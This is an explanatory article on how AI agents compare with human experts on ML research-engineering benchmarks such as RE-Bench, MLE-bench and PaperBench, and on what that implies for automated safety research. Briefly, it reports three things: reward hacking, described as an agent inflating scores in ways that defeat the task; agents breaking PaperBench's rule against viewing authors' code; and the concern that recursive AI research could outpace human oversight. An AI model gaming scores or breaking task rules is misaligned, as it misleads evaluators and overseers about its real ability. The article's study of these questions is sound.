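# How well AI agents perform on machine-learning research engineering, and what this implies for automated safety research

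## Research engineering, AI agents and how they are compared with people

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most research in the field is experimental. Researchers think of a better way to train a model, write code to try it, run the code on specialised chips for hours or weeks, and examine the results. Research engineering is the practical work of building, running, debugging and improving these experiments. Since 2024 several groups have measured how well AI systems do this work, and some have given the same tasks to human experts. The comparison matters outside the laboratories too, because a system that can run experiments on AI might speed up the development of more powerful AI and might also help make it safe.

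### One small project from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question mentions killing. Testing this might take one person two weeks. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides AI research into six phases that fit such a project well: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

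In the decide phase, the researcher judges whether the question is worth two weeks and a share of the group's chips. In the design phase, they choose which chatbot to use, how many examples of refusal to train it on, and what to compare it with. The comparison could be a copy given the same amount of training on unrelated text, since otherwise any change might come from extra training in general. To build the experiment, the researcher collects the examples, writes a training script and writes a second program that counts refusals. During the run phase, the job crashes overnight because the chip has run out of memory, and the researcher restarts it with smaller batches of data. By the end of the week, the counting program shows refusals of harmless questions rising from 2 percent to 9 percent. In the analyze phase, the researcher reads some of the answers and finds that the program has been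 counting "I can't recommend this film enough" as a refusal. Fixing the bug lowers the figure to 5 percent, which may or may not be worth reporting. In the communicate phase, the researcher writes up the work and debates it with colleagues.

The build and run phases are almost entirely research engineering. So are parts of the phases before and after them, such as turning a design into a specification or finding the fault in the counting program. Choosing the question, choosing the comparison and deciding whether three percentage points mean anything require what is usually called research judgment, which is skill at choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results where no quick score exists. The two kinds of work overlap, since the researcher found the bug only by being suspicious enough of a pleasing result to read the answers.

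Epoch AI splits its phases into more than sixty tasks. The Run phase, for instance, includes monitoring training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working. Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, a person still directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, under supervision. These ratings are the staff's own estimates, which Epoch AI admits are subjective. The list of tasks is more useful for interpreting benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. When a benchmark score rises, readers can use the list to see which parts of a researcher's job the improvement covers.

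In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, some participants described their work in ways that suggested that agents able to pass the existing tests of implementation and debugging might take over half of their working hours. If half the hours were removed and the other half stayed the same, a project would finish at most twice as fast, and only if nothing else held it up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its own researchers use agents, similarly argues that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and become the bottlenecks, and that computing power also limits progress.

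### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write and run code over many steps. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, memory and loop.

If an agent takes on the refusal project, the scaffold first gives the model a task description and a list of available tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open the training script. The scaffold runs the command on a real computer and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. When the model writes a change to the script, the scaffold saves the script and runs it. If this produces an error message, the model has to deal with the error. The loop continues until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

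A test score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and a poor scaffold can lower a good model's score. To guard against this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the scored tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead repeated one of their two experiments with another company's model in that company's own scaffold, and nearly all the weaknesses recurred. The check was informative because the second run also went badly. If it had gone well, the improvement could have come from either the model or the scaffold.

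### What makes a comparison fair

A human baseline is the measured result of people attempting the same task as the AI under stated conditions, but papers often omit those conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks from a neighbouring field, the testing of models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and just one stated a time limit for the people. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires testers to report details that can each affect the result: the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's.

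In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. These contractors were unfamiliar with the code. On a handful of real repair jobs from one of METR's own code repositories, the people who maintained the code finished 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One job took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On another, the maintainer earned full marks in 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 minutes and earned a quarter of the marks. The maintainers had context that experienced employees bring to a task and most outside experts lack. They knew which bugs had turned up before, where things were in the code, and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

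The agents in that experiment did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. So an agent that matches a hired expert may still perform much worse than the colleague who wrote the code. A handful of tasks from one project is too few to measure the gap precisely, but familiarity with the code probably makes some difference.

How people are paid also affects the comparison. Kwa and colleagues offered bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast, and found that this encouraged some contractors to guess or give up early and move on to a task with better expected earnings. Counting those attempts as human failures would make the agents look too strong by comparison. They left failed attempts out when estimating how long each task takes, but this has the opposite drawback of making the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because the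 people who got stuck on them drop out of the average.

Studies also differ in whether the people they compare agents with may use AI, so "human level" can mean different things in different studies. People could use AI on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. The contractors on METR's other long tasks could not use it. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post that applies METR's method to a different benchmark, uses a median AI researcher without AI help as its baseline and relies on a language model's estimates of how long that person would need.

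Time and computing power are hard to equalise between agents and people because an agent's advantage depends on how many chips are available. If each training run takes 40 minutes on a single chip, eight hours allow twelve runs, and an agent gains little from typing faster than a person. With ten chips, the agent may gain a great deal, since it can watch ten runs without tiring. Another option is to limit spending. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days, $3,000 for language model use and further credit for chips, to work on questions that had occupied human researchers for months.

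METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) addresses several of these problems through its design. Every participant in this pilot study had eight hours of active human time to make the same training script run faster. METR randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so that differences in skill would tend to even out. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares the two models as assistants, but does not measure how well either would do alone or how well people would do without one.

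An agent can also try again at little cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Researchers call the highest score among *k* independent attempts best-of-*k*. Comparing an agent's best-of-8 with one attempt by one person favors the agent unless its total time and cost stay within the person's.

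Repetition helps less than the formula suggests, because some tasks are beyond a given agent. METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Taking the best attempt on each task would bring its success rate to about two thirds, whereas an agent with an even chance on every task would reach 98 percent with six attempts. Someone also has to identify the best attempt, which is easy only when the attempts are scored.

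A verifiable task is one whose success a program can check quickly. Speeding up the refusal project's training script is verifiable because a program can run the script, time it and confirm that the resulting model has not changed, but a program can't quickly check whether the project has found anything interesting. Automatic scoring is cheap, repeatable and free of favouritism, but it limits tests to tasks with a known measure of success. It also leaves room for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

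Human grading also has problems. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote a paper. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the one that is accepted. Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues instead asked researchers with unpublished papers to grade an agent's attempt at the same research question. These graders knew the subject very well, but they also knew that a machine had written the paper, and they may have preferred their own approach. The method takes so much expert time that the study covered only two papers.

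### What a two-hour task is

Studies of agents often describe a task by how long it would take a person. METR calls something a two-hour task if a skilled person with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, could complete it in two hours. The figure measures how difficult the task is. According to METR, an agent that completes the task is typically several times faster than a person, because it often writes in one go what a person would write in stages and has fewer things to look up. An agent may also spend ten hours on a two-hour task and fail.

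Some of the person's two hours has little to do with the problem itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do a routine operation. A maintainer who was 5 to 18 times faster than the contractor would finish the two-hour task in 7 to 24 minutes. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task here is one where each step depends on what earlier steps found, as in debugging a complicated system.

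METR uses the time tasks take people to calculate an agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. OpenAI measured how long agents ran instead. It calculated that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. This figure doesn't measure how difficult the agents' work was or how well they did it.

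Human baselines become scarce as tasks get longer, because evaluators have to pay experts to complete them. METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks listed on its results page. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

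### Why the comparison matters for safety

AI companies' safety policies treat automated AI research as a capability to watch for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas in which new abilities could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In March 2025 Anthropic added two thresholds for AI research to its policy: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Both policies reflect the worry that if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster, people may lose the ability to follow what is happening, let alone stop it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according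 to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

Automating research engineering could also help empirical safety research, which tests the safety and alignment of AI systems by experiment rather than by theory alone. Alignment means getting a system to follow human intentions and values. The refusal project, a small example of this research, needs datasets, training scripts and someone to restart jobs that crash overnight, just as research on making models more capable does. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full automation safely. Fortune (2026) found that many safety experts feared alignment would not keep up with the acceleration elsewhere.

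There is some reason to fear that agents will speed up the work of making AI powerful more than the work of making it safe. This could happen if they improve mainly on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Timing a training script shows whether it has become faster, but no program can certify in a few minutes that a model is honest or will stay under control. However, safety researchers also spend much of their week on engineering, and agents that took over only that part could still free a good deal of time for the rest. Which effect is larger depends on how close agents come to human experts at research engineering, under what conditions, and whether that skill carries over to safety experiments whose results nobody can check quickly.

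## RE-Bench: agents and experts on the same seven tasks

In November 2024 METR released *RE-Bench* (Research Engineering Benchmark), the first study in which AI agents and human experts attempted the same machine-learning research tasks under closely matched conditions. It consists of seven tasks and the records of 71 attempts at them by 61 experts, who had eight hours per attempt. METR presented the work in 2025 at ICML, one of the main conferences in the field. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in the study, but laboratories still compare new models with its human scores.

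### The tasks

Each participant, human or agent, gets a computer, a written goal and a starting solution that works but performs badly. Most of the tasks also come with one or more H100s, the Nvidia chips that many laboratories were using to train AI models in 2024. On six of the seven tasks, participants can run a scoring program whenever they like. METR also wrote a strong reference solution for each task, but participants do not see it. METR keeps these solutions in password-protected files and asks users not to publish them, because a model trained on them could reproduce them from memory.

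| Task | Goal | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program that computes running totals on a graphics chip | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled | Error in predicting text |
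| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one | Quality of the settings and accuracy of the prediction |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words without using certain standard operations, such as division | Error in predicting text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into a useful chatbot | How often another language model prefers its answers |
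| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and software that help GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | Share of problems solved |

In the second task, participants write a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. It has to compute a variant of the prefix sum, a list of running totals (3, 1, 4, 2 becomes 3, 4, 8, 10). An ordinary processor can work through the list from left to right. A graphics chip gets its speed from thousands of small processors working at once, which is awkward when each total seems to depend on the one before it. Programmers usually solve this by cutting the list into blocks. Each group of processors computes the running totals within its own block, and the program then adds the sum of all earlier blocks to each total. Most of the remaining time goes on moving numbers in and out of memory, so a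 good kernel reads each number as few times as possible. Participants had to know these techniques or work them out, but they could time every attempt immediately. They could write the kernel in Triton, a programming language for graphics chips that relatively few people knew well in 2024.

Participants get no such help in the Scaling Law Experiment. With a fixed amount of computation, a researcher can train a large model for a few steps or a smaller one for many steps, and a poor choice wastes some of that computation. Participants have to choose the model's width and the number of training steps for a run of 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, and predict how well the resulting model will perform. Each of their own experiments may use at most 10^16 operations, a fiftieth of the computation in that run.

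The usual approach is to train a range of small models, find the best width at each level of computation, and extend the trend. If the best width *w* grows with computation *C* as *w* = *aC*^*b*, then plotting *w* against *C* on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope *b*. The further the line is extended, the more an error in the slope matters. Someone who gets the width right at 10^16 operations but overestimates *b* by 0.05 will choose a width about 1.2 times the best one at the target, which uses 50 times as much computation (50^0.05 ≈ 1.2). Participants see no score until they have finished, so they can't improve by trial and error and must decide how much to trust their measurements. This is probably the closest of the seven tasks to a test of research judgment.

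### The experts

METR recruited experts through its professional network, among applicants for its research jobs, and from graduate programmes in machine learning. The experts could search the web and use AI assistants, and METR tried to give them tasks that suited their experience. They improved on the starting solution in 82 percent of their 71 attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24 percent. The tasks were therefore hard but feasible in a working day, and the experts' results varied widely.

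### Putting the scores on one scale

Seconds of running time and shares of contest problems cannot be averaged directly. METR therefore converts each raw score so that the starting solution gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1:

normalized score = (raw score − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, the starting script takes 300 seconds, the human reference solution takes 94 and the agent's version takes 47, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of that model's test results. METR uses the logarithm of the running time as the raw score, so each halving of the time improves the score by the same amount. The reference solution improves on the starting script by ln(300 ÷ 94), or 1.16, and the agent's version by ln(300 ÷ 47), or 1.85. The agent's normalized score is the second figure divided by the first, or 1.60.

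Without the logarithm, the same result would come to (300 − 47) ÷ (300 − 94), or 1.23. Google DeepMind describes it as double the human baseline, which matches the ratio of the two running times, 94 to 47, not either normalized score. Because all three figures describe the same result, a claim that an agent scored "twice" as high as a person means little without the scale.

The scale also has no upper limit, so one exceptional result can greatly raise the average when there are so few tasks. For example, an agent that scores 3 on one task and 0.5 on four others averages 1.0, the same as an agent that matches the reference solution on all five.

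### Splitting a time budget

A time budget of 32 hours can be split into four attempts of eight hours, sixteen of two hours or sixty-four of half an hour. Best-of-*k* scoring, which counts only the best attempt, suits most of these tasks because an agent can run the scoring program itself and submit its best solution. An agent could not identify its best solution on the Scaling Law Experiment, so Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) averages the attempts on that task instead.

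The best way to split the time budget depended on the agent. METR tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, the leading public models of late 2024, in two scaffolds. Modular is METR's own scaffold. AIDE drafts several solutions, scores them and keeps trying to improve the most promising one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in Modular with many 30-minute attempts, while o1-preview did best in AIDE with two-hour attempts. Neither did better by working on one solution for the whole day.

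Human scores for budgets above eight hours also come from several attempts. The score at 32 hours, for example, is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different experts. For budgets below eight hours, METR used the scores experts had reached partway through their attempts. This probably understates what people could do in two hours, since someone with eight hours may sensibly spend the first two reading the code and planning.

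### Agents ahead at two hours, people ahead at eight

With a total budget of two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored about twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours.

The agents' early lead came largely from speed. METR found that they ran the scoring program about 25 to 37 times an hour, depending on the scaffold, while experts ran it about three times an hour. An agent could test one plausible solution and start on another before a person had finished reading the instructions. The agents also knew a great deal about machine learning. In Optimize a Kernel, a task that requires specialised knowledge and rewards rapid testing, an agent running o1-preview wrote a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who tried it.

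Most attempts by agents went much worse, and many ended close to where they had started. According to METR, the agents often failed to react sensibly to new information and had trouble building on their own progress. They held on to wrong assumptions after evidence contradicted them. They also struggled with practical problems, such as leftover processes still occupying a chip's memory. A person who runs into such a problem usually understands the system better an hour later, but the agents tended to keep producing variations of what they had already tried.

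Repeated attempts could make up for some of this, but with diminishing returns. Suppose an agent scores 0 on 80 percent of its attempts, 0.5 on 15 percent and 1 on the remaining 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is like the one METR saw. The expected best score over *k* attempts is then ½(1 − 0.8^*k*) + ½(1 − 0.95^*k*), which is 0.13 for one attempt, 0.39 for four, 0.77 for sixteen and 0.98 for sixty-four. Early repeats help a lot because the agent usually scores 0 and another attempt may do better. But however many hours the agent gets, repeats can't raise its best score above 1, the most it can score in a single attempt.

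The experts improved within an attempt, which explains why they had caught up by eight hours. Their larger lead at 32 hours must have a different cause, since by then they were also relying on the best of several attempts. They gained more from repeated attempts because they differed so much from one another. If each expert has a 24 percent chance of matching the reference solution, the chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − 0.76^4, or 67 percent. This figure is rough because some tasks were harder than others, but it suggests that much of the human advantage at 32 hours came from having four different people try. The study does not show how well one person would do in 32 hours.

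The agents were much cheaper than the experts. An eight-hour agent run cost about $123 in language model use on average, while METR paid its experts about $1,855 per attempt. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips. Comparing the two over equal hours therefore means spending about fifteen times as much on the experts. However, the agents' returns had already begun to flatten, so spending fifteen times as much on them would have raised their scores by much less than a factor of fifteen.

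### Weaknesses of the comparison

RE-Bench has only seven tasks, and the 71 expert attempts come to about ten per task, so one unusually good or bad expert can noticeably change the human average on a task. People from METR's professional network also tended to score higher than the graduate students, so a different mix of recruits would have moved the human curve and the point where it crosses the agents' curve. The experts were only narrowly ahead at eight hours, and a modest change in recruitment might have put the agents ahead. The fourfold gap at two hours and the twofold gap at 32 hours are harder to explain this way.

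METR gave several reasons to think that the tasks favor agents over people. It chose tasks on which a person can make progress within eight hours, whereas real research projects often last months. The goals were clear and participants could get most scores quickly, which helps agents that learn by trial and error. The codebases were small and self-contained, so participants had little to learn about how the parts fit together. They also didn't have to coordinate with colleagues or manage several connected experiments. METR therefore expected agents to compare less well with people on real research than on the benchmark.

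The RE-Bench experts, like the contractors on METR's repair jobs, were all new to the code they were given. A researcher at an AI company who has spent a year on one training script would probably speed it up more than most of them could.

Some features of the study favoured people. METR put only limited effort into the scaffolds, and better ones might have raised the agents' scores without any change in the models. The experts also had AI assistants. It is hard to say how these effects compare with those of the difficulties METR lists as missing from the tasks, but the missing difficulties seem to matter more. None of the seven tasks involves a long project or a large codebase, and a better scaffold would not change that.

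### How newer models score

Google DeepMind's safety policy defines capability levels that require stronger precautions. One is the ability to do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost. A high enough RE-Bench score triggers an alert before a model reaches that level. Google DeepMind leaves out the two tasks that need internet access, the GPT-2 chatbot and the Rust contests, and uses the Modular scaffold with minimal changes. Each agent gets sixteen two-hour attempts, or 32 hours in total, on each remaining task.

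Google DeepMind runs 24 attempts to reduce the effect of luck, then repeatedly draws samples of sixteen from them and records the best score in each sample. The spread of those best scores gives a margin of error. Luck still plays a part, because one unusually good run can set the result in many samples. If attempts can be drawn more than once, as is normal with this method, each attempt has a 49 percent chance (1 − (23/24)^16) of appearing in a given sample, so the best run would set the result in about half of them.

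Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives an average normalized score of 0.96 for the model, which considers several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro reached 1.04 in November 2025. It scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three tasks. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. Some of that gain may come from the additional reasoning rather than the newer model.

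In 2024, people scored twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was beating the reference solution on average with the same total budget, while the best of four experts would match that solution only about two-thirds of the time, by the rough estimate above. People are therefore very unlikely to still have a twofold lead on these five tasks. It is less certain that Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead, because its average could be above 1 (the reference solution's score) despite a weak result on one task, and the best experts also scored above 1.

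METR's own records contain results for more models. METR also uses the seven tasks in measuring time horizons, for which it counts each attempt as a success or a failure instead of giving it a normalized score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a web page that compiles these results, lists the following success rates:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
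| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These rates come from individual attempts, not the best of several. Choosing the best can make a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 in Google DeepMind's tests, where it had sixteen attempts per task, but succeeded on only 35 percent of its attempts in METR's. The two sets of tests also differ in their tasks and scoring, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole gap.

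The table ranks the models only roughly. GPT-5.3-Codex comes below GPT-5, an older model from the same company. With only seven tasks, a few failures can lower a model's success rate considerably, and Stanford AIMS Lab's figures do not show why an attempt failed. But the difference between 9 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 97 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 is far too large to be noise. Those two models come from the same company and are less than two years apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two best models in the original study, where it depended on best-of-*k* to compete with people. Claude Opus 4.6 now succeeds so often that the benchmark has almost no room to register further progress on this measure.

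These results suggest that people no longer outperform agents at long time budgets on tasks of this kind. The evidence is indirect, because Google DeepMind took its human scores from the 2024 study rather than recruiting new experts. Experts today would have much better AI assistants and would presumably score higher, although it would be harder to tell how much of the score came from their own work. The success rates also cannot show how far ahead of people the best agents now are. Measuring that would require giving experts and current agents the same harder tasks, with enough time for people to benefit from the understanding they build up.

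A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a research team's job. Google DeepMind reasons that RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. A model that does well might still fail at everything the benchmark leaves out. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 1.27 was below the alert threshold, which means that Google DeepMind set the threshold well above the level of a good human solution. Eight months later, in October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, but that people remained involved and the process as a whole had not accelerated significantly.

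## Kaggle competitions and paper replication: MLE-bench and PaperBench

Paying experts for a full day per attempt is expensive, and RE-Bench covers only seven tasks. OpenAI built two benchmarks that include more tasks by using existing human work. MLE-bench compares agents' scores with the final leaderboards of past machine-learning competitions. PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers, and OpenAI also had a few researchers attempt the same task.

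### Seventy-five old competitions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants train a model on data that comes with answers, such as photographs of skin marked as cancerous or benign. They then submit predictions for further examples whose answers the organisers withhold, and a leaderboard ranks entrants by score. For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 completed competitions and chose 75 that resembled current engineering work and could be graded by the team itself. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the other 15 would take longer.

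An agent gets the competition's description, its data and 24 hours on a machine with one graphics chip. It can check that its file of predictions has the right format, but it doesn't learn its score. The graders then find where the score would have placed on the old leaderboard and award a medal by Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams entered:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
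| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entered |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entered |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 200 earn at least a bronze medal and the top 14 earn gold. With 200 teams, an agent that finishes 80th still earns bronze. MLE-bench's headline score is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

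The best agent in 2024, o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, won a medal in 16.9 percent of attempts and beat the median entrant in 29.4 percent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won medals in 8.7 percent of attempts in AIDE but only 4.4 and 0.8 percent in two general-purpose scaffolds, where it often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full day. Extra attempts helped more than extra time. With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1 percent of competitions, while giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate only to 11.8 percent. A second GPU made no clear difference, and in the logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use it.

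### Why a leaderboard is a weak baseline

No one recorded how long the people on these Kaggle leaderboards worked. Many spent weeks or months, used whatever hardware they had, and could often submit five entries a day and see how each one scored. The agents had one day and could not see their scores, but they had newer methods and software than entrants in older competitions had. Some of these differences favor the people and others favor the agents, and no one has measured how large the effects are.

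Anyone can enter a Kaggle competition, so entrants range from beginners to professionals. Beating the median entrant is therefore weak evidence of skill, and finishing in the top tenth does not mean that an agent would beat ten experts screened for skill. Winning a medal in all 75 MLE-bench competitions would still be extraordinary, since only nine people had more than 75 Kaggle medals when the benchmark came out.

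Contamination is also a problem, because entrants post their solutions online and a model may have learned them in training. For many competitions, Chan and colleagues had to build new test sets out of the public training data, so the answers may be online too. They found that an early version of GPT-4 could reproduce rows from the dataset of one well-known Kaggle competition, which is not among the 75. They then checked whether GPT-4o did better on competitions whose web pages it seemed to have learned well, and found no such pattern. When they rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise where they came from, GPT-4o's score only fell from 8.5 to 8.4 percent. These checks suggest that contamination had little effect on GPT-4o's score, but they did not cover later models.

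### Medals in 2026

By February 2026, the best systems without known leaks won medals in 61.3 percent of attempts, according to *mle bench*, the benchmark's code page and official leaderboard. Two systems reached that figure, both built mainly around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Another system, which combined four models, reached 77.8 percent, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test answers. In one competition with a leak, entrants predict whether people who ask strangers for a free pizza will get one, and a column in the data gives the username of the person who bought it. The maintainers list leaks of this kind in four of the benchmark's 75 competitions, which could account for at most about five points of the system's 16-point lead.

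A medal rate doesn't show how far above or below the medal threshold an agent finished. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the share of entrants its agent would have beaten on 30 of the competitions. With eight graphics chips, the average was 81.5 percent after 24 hours and 83.1 percent after 72. Earlier agents had tended to get worse on long runs, apparently because they overfitted, or tuned their solutions to quirks of the data they were checking against. Hambardzumyan and colleagues traced most of this decline to noisy scoring. Longer runs improved results once they kept the checking data the same and hid its answers from the agent.

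High scores no longer require a very large model. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained a small open model on other Kaggle competitions and similar tasks, rewarding it partly for reaching medal thresholds. The share of attempts in which it won medals on the 22 easiest competitions rose from 37.9 to 72.7 percent. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3 percent in the same scaffold, a lead of one competition in 22. The small model also improved on some problems outside Kaggle, so it had learned more than how to win medals. But practice on similar contests can nearly double a score, which makes the score a poor guide to how an agent would handle less familiar work.

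Kaggle problems also come with clean data and a clear measure of success. Chan and colleagues point out that people doing real AI research often have to work out which data and measure to use.

### Rebuilding twenty papers from scratch

Replicating a paper requires more interpretation, because the agent has to work out from the text what to build. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built *PaperBench* from 20 papers that ICML had selected for special presentation in 2024. They left out papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from human participants. The agent reads the paper and some clarifications from its authors, then writes all the code itself. It may search the web but may not look at the authors' code. The team found 10 violations of this rule in 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

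The agent's submission must include a script that runs every experiment. The graders run it on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent copied from the paper. They then score the submission against a tree of requirements, which OpenAI wrote with one of the paper's authors over several weeks. The tree splits each broad requirement into narrower ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these final requirements, each of which passes or fails. Each broader requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

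Final requirements come in three types. A code requirement passes if the program looks correct, an execution requirement if that part of the program actually runs, and a result requirement if the output agrees with the paper. Agents can therefore earn partial credit for unfinished work, which can add up to a great deal. Suppose the refusal project described earlier had become a paper, with a small invented tree of two equally weighted branches:

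| Branch | Requirement | Type | Share of total | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Train a chatbot on refusals | Code | 1/6 | Pass |
| Set-up | Train a comparison copy on unrelated text | Code | 1/6 | Pass |
| Set-up | Count refusals | Code | 1/6 | Pass |
| Experiment | Test both copies on harmless questions | Code | 1/8 | Pass |
| Experiment | Both copies finish training and testing | Execution | 1/8 | Fail |
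| Experiment | Refusals rise more in the copy trained on refusals | Result | 1/4 | Fail |

The agent has written good code, but the script runs out of memory during training. It gets full marks for the set-up and a quarter of the marks for the experiment, so its total is (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or 62.5 percent. It has not found out whether training on refusals has any effect. If it fixed the crash but a remaining bug reversed the result, it would score 75 percent.

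The first agents earned their points in much the same way. Starace and colleagues broke the scores down by type of requirement:

| | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, kept working for 12 hours | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, kept working for 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which is probably too short for much of the training these papers describe. The graders allowed 12 hours. The people did better in every column, but they also reproduced less than 10% of the results by weight.

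### The AI judge

Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge, at about $66 per submission. To check the judge, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared its grades with theirs. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is high only if the judge passes most of the requirements that the human graders passed and few that they failed. The judge scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing scores 0.49.

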